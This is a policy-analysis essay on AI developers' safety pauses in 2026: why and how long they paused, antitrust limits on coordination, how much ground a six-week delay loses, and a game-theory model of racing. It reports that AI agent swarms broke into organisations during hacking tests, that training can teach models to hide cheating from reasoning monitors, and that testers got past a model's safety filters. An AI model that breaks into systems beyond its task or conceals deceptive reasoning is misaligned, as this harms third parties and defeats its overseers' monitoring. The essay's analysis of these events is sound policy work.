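The two baselines soon led to different obligations. On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), says the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. The safety report for its newest model, dated one day earlier, said the model itself had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

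Under version 2, most people thought a similar threshold would require protection against state-backed theft. Anthropic would have had to provide that protection, pause, or use the footnote. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to carry out its own plans, which include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It must delay only if one of the first two commitments to competitors applies, and neither applies if some rivals are close behind and their safeguards are hard to verify.

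Karnofsky had argued that a company would assess its models more honestly if a frank answer no longer led to a pause. The November announcement fits this, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be frank. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed almost four months after that date.

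METR had unusual access to Anthropic. It saw private data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Anthropic and its competitors face the same difficulty when deciding whether to trust each other's restraint.

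### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

Another norm among AI developers is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its output in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating or deception. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if a grader can see the reasoning and penalises any mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Showing graders the reasoning might still catch some bad behaviour sooner. A developer that follows the norm while its rivals don't may lose that benefit for one training run, but it can change its mind in the next, without new skills or anyone's permission. A developer that breaks the norm can also stop in the next run, but it may no longer know whether the reasoning of the model it has already trained reliably reflects what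 the model does. If it uses that model's output to train others, the problem may spread to them. It could go back to a copy saved before that training, but it would lose whatever the model had learned since. As long as nobody knows how lasting the damage is, option value favours hiding the reasoning from graders.

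## Pauses and delays at AI developers in 2026

A developer that pauses training keeps its chips, its staff and the weights of every model it has built, so its restoration lag is close to zero. The irreversibility claim can therefore apply only to its position relative to rivals that kept training. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, and their pauses give a rough idea of how far a developer falls behind.

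### What stopped and what resumed

| 2026 | Developer | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February–June** | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | The hold ended in June |
| **July–August** | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | The environments stayed out of use for several weeks |
| **August** | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | The largest run went ahead on 28 August |
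| **September** | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI announced more powerful models in later months |
| **November–January** | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Due to start in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its safeguards |

Mythos is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release to the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that by waiting the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

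The US government imposed other delays. In May it vetoed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #167*. In June it blocked the deployment of Fable, another Anthropic model, and then told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. These delays weren't restraint, because the companies didn't choose them, and since they affected both companies, they probably had little effect on the competition between them.

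Most of the later pauses followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the summer, Anthropic paused some of its environments for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes.

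OpenAI had a second reason to stop in August, because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The Free Press Journal reported that many research projects on Astra and on hacking stayed paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold, and released it in early September with added safeguards.

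The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* describes the halt in training as temporary. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and put the engineers to work on securing its systems (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

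Anthropic's last delay differs from the others because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, would start at least six weeks late. His stated aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters that make model weights harder to steal (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*,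 2026).

### Which steps rivals matched

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and later reaching an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others to act.

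OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied almost at once that "we will do the same", and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Rivals did not match the steps that required greater sacrifices. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos in the spring, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos in a government test of hacking. OpenAI relied on filters to block dangerous requests, but British government testers got past them with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the testers could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

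The roles were reversed in September, when OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals released new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the day of the halt. Google announced its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, at first with restricted access, and a workplace agent on 8 October. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from the large US developers that month and cites a tally of 16 from Chinese companies.

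Altman and Brockman answered the November delay within hours, in a post called "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They did not announce a delay of their own. They favour measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI will publish its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently.

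OpenAI also complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). This lack of information is a serious obstacle to any form of tit-for-tat, because only the company training a model can see when a run starts or stops. The companies' pauses overlapped in July and August, which will have reduced the change in their relative positions, but each company was reacting mainly to its own failures.

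### What competitors may agree

An industry-wide pause would protect every developer's competitive position, but Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main legal obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A company that delays its own model without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so the Sherman Act does not prohibit the delay. Competitors are usually also allowed to agree on common safety tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. They may campaign together for a law, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. An agreement not to start large training runs before January is much riskier, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output.

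A good motive does little to defend an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left any exceptions on that ground to Congress.

Altman wrote on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to give the public confidence, through measures such as independent auditors and a written argument for safety before each major training run (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). A company can take these measures alone, so he may not have been disagreeing with Amodei, although he seemed to be. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics had already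 called the chief executives' informal agreement a cartel, although publicly endorsing an essay is very different from agreeing on dates.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause the related research. Other developers would hear of it and pause too, and all of them would resume once they met certain safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. This reduces the legal risk but leaves each company free to continue.

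A law that bound every developer would solve both problems. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever considered a common limit on yearly capability growth. Amodei now wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version of this rule on itself, with an exception for safety research. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to pace development.

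### How much ground six weeks loses

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. The best score has recently risen by roughly 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks (15 × 6/52). Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Epoch's finding that Chinese models trail the US frontier by about seven months on average. The table converts these gaps into points at the same rate, taking "a few months" to mean three.

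| Gap | Index points | Share that six weeks would use up |
|---|---|---|
| **Three months, between leading US developers** | 3.8 | 46% |
| **Seven months, between the US and Chinese frontiers** | 8.8 | 20% |
| **Twelve months, Amodei's upper figure for China** | 15 | 12% |

A six-week delay therefore sets a developer back a lot against OpenAI or Google, but only modestly against Chinese developers. An American company with a one-month lead would lose first place, at least for a while.

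The estimated loss of 1.7 points is probably too high for Anthropic. If smaller research projects make up for two of the six weeks, the loss falls to about 1.2 points. Anthropic may also improve its existing models while the next one is delayed. But Amodei says he will extend the delay if the safeguards aren't ready in January, and another six weeks would double the loss. OpenAI lost at most 0.6 points from its two-week pause in August, because the pause covered only some of its training.

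A company that delays a release loses sales even if its research continues, and its customers have alternatives. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which is only slightly less capable than the newest American models. A typical task with it costs about a third as much as with Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of its announcement, but a large index provider was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how much investors thought six weeks were worth.

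### When a lead compounds

These estimates assume a steady pace. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a late start could matter more. Suppose two developers are level and one stops for six weeks. Each gains 15 points a year at first, and that rate doubles with each year of work. The developer that stopped is 1.8 points behind when it restarts, 3.3 points behind a year after the pause began, and 6.7 points behind after two years.

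Yet the follower stays exactly six weeks behind. It takes the same path as its rival from a later start, and the gap in points widens only because each six weeks brings more progress than the last. The gap in time grows if the leader gains something the follower won't have when it reaches the same stage, such as a larger share of the world's chips or the best researchers, and shrinks if the follower can copy the leader.

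Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the potential for runaway progress as one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient also does research twice as fast. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, they slow down. Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily while efficiency has multiplied, so a point on the index is more like a doubling of efficiency than a fixed amount of it. A six-week gap would then keep widening in points only if r were above 1.

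Some evidence suggested that AI development accelerated in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If the pace in the example were multiplied by 1.3 to 3 each year, the gap after one year would be between 2.2 and 4.9 points. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. In September, Pachocki said that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into AI that improves itself, Business Standard reported.

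Other evidence is less dramatic. Epoch, using data up to the start of September, estimated that the frontier had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a recent doubling. Its figures depend on released models, so they may lag behind what developers have in-house. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet.

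There is therefore evidence that research sped up in at least one company, but not that r is above 1. A doubling of the pace in one year could be a one-off gain from better tools. Even with strong acceleration, a six-week delay would become a permanent loss only if the leader used that time to shut others out, for example by disabling their systems or buying up the chip supply. A leader could promise not to do this, but would face the commitment problem that Fearon described for rising states.

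### A model of the race

The fear of losing position can also affect how much safety a developer chooses in the first place. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their race works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A larger μ makes skill more important compared with taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (a disaster is certain if it wins) to 1 (no risk).
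3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. A disaster follows with probability 1 − s, using the winner's safety level, and is worth 0 to everyone. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

The result depends on what teams know when they choose s. If they know nothing about capabilities, not even their own, each chooses s = μ/(ne) in equilibrium. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. When a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses 1. The table shows the chance of a disaster for μ = 4 and e = 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

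| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 20% |
| **Their own capability** | 8% | 33% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Information also increases the danger here. When capabilities are public and e is 1, the runner-up would accept any risk to win, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. But more information does not always add to the danger. With μ = 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing and a 67% chance if each knows its own capability, and the chance stays at 67% if each also knows the other's.

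If hostility between teams (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five teams that know only their own capability drops from 33% to 4%. A developer that would be fairly content to see a careful rival win has much less reason to cut corners.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, relates the risks each state takes in a race to how close the race is and how much each would lose if the other won. The pressure on the side that is behind has a precedent in aviation. Boeing hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out.

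The model by Armstrong and his co-authors helps to explain why the 2026 pauses were short. A leading developer can use its lead to work on safety, but a six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead. The model also suggests that OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity could be dangerous. A rival that learns from the figures that it is only slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. Embedded evaluators can check a company's precautions as well as its capabilities. In the model, teams choose their safety levels without seeing each other's, so none can offer to be careful on condition that the others are too. Evaluators who confirmed each company's precautions to its rivals would make such an offer possible.

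Several of the model's assumptions fit the industry poorly. The model assumes a single race in which one team wins everything and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. In 2026 several companies sold AI models of similar quality, the lead changed between them, and a developer in third place could have caused a serious accident. A company that paused briefly would therefore lose less than in the model, because it could compete again in later rounds. But its pause would remove only part of the danger, because other developers could still cause an accident.

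### The critics

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had estimated that America led China by six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

That argument assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, but ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that it does. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by one estimate should put them about 13 months ahead. But Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called *distillation*. If American developers waited six more months to release their models, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for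 new outputs to train on, and the lead might not shrink at all. Slowing the training itself would probably shrink the lead but not eliminate it. These estimates rest on little evidence, and American companies are now trying to block distillation. If they succeed, a US slowdown will do less to slow China.

Even if every American developer had stopped for six weeks and no Chinese developer had slowed down, a seven-month lead would have fallen to about five and a half months. But only Anthropic delayed its pretraining, and the national lead depends on whichever American company is in front. Sacks has a stronger case against repeated delays, since about five delays of this length across the whole American industry could use up the lead.

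Other critics think the pauses serve the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when pretraining begins. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. After the shares began trading in November, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible leadership. New versions of Fable and Mythos still came out on schedule. Tech Trenches also argues that the testing and waiting periods Amodei wants to make compulsory would be easy for Anthropic but hard for a smaller company trying to catch up.

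The complaint about verification is justified, and it applies equally to OpenAI's pauses. But the prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay is real because, as Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement there carries legal risks. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that releases several models a season will nearly always have a launch close to any essay. The best evidence for self-interest is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. It would have let the government seek a court order against a model only if a disaster was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to revise the part about state laws, and Amodei's November proposals are much stricter than the draft.

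Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing far too little. He considers even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy badly inadequate, and thinks Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would notice if it couldn't. Amodei's own figures partly support this criticism. In September he wrote that an extra "year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time.

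A company acting alone could hardly sustain a much longer delay. A year's delay would be four times as long as a typical three-month lead, and rivals would reach the dangerous capabilities anyway. The case for a much longer delay is therefore mainly a case for binding several developers at once, but the two governments whose consent matters most, the US and China, have shown little interest in that. Trump dismissed the idea, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.
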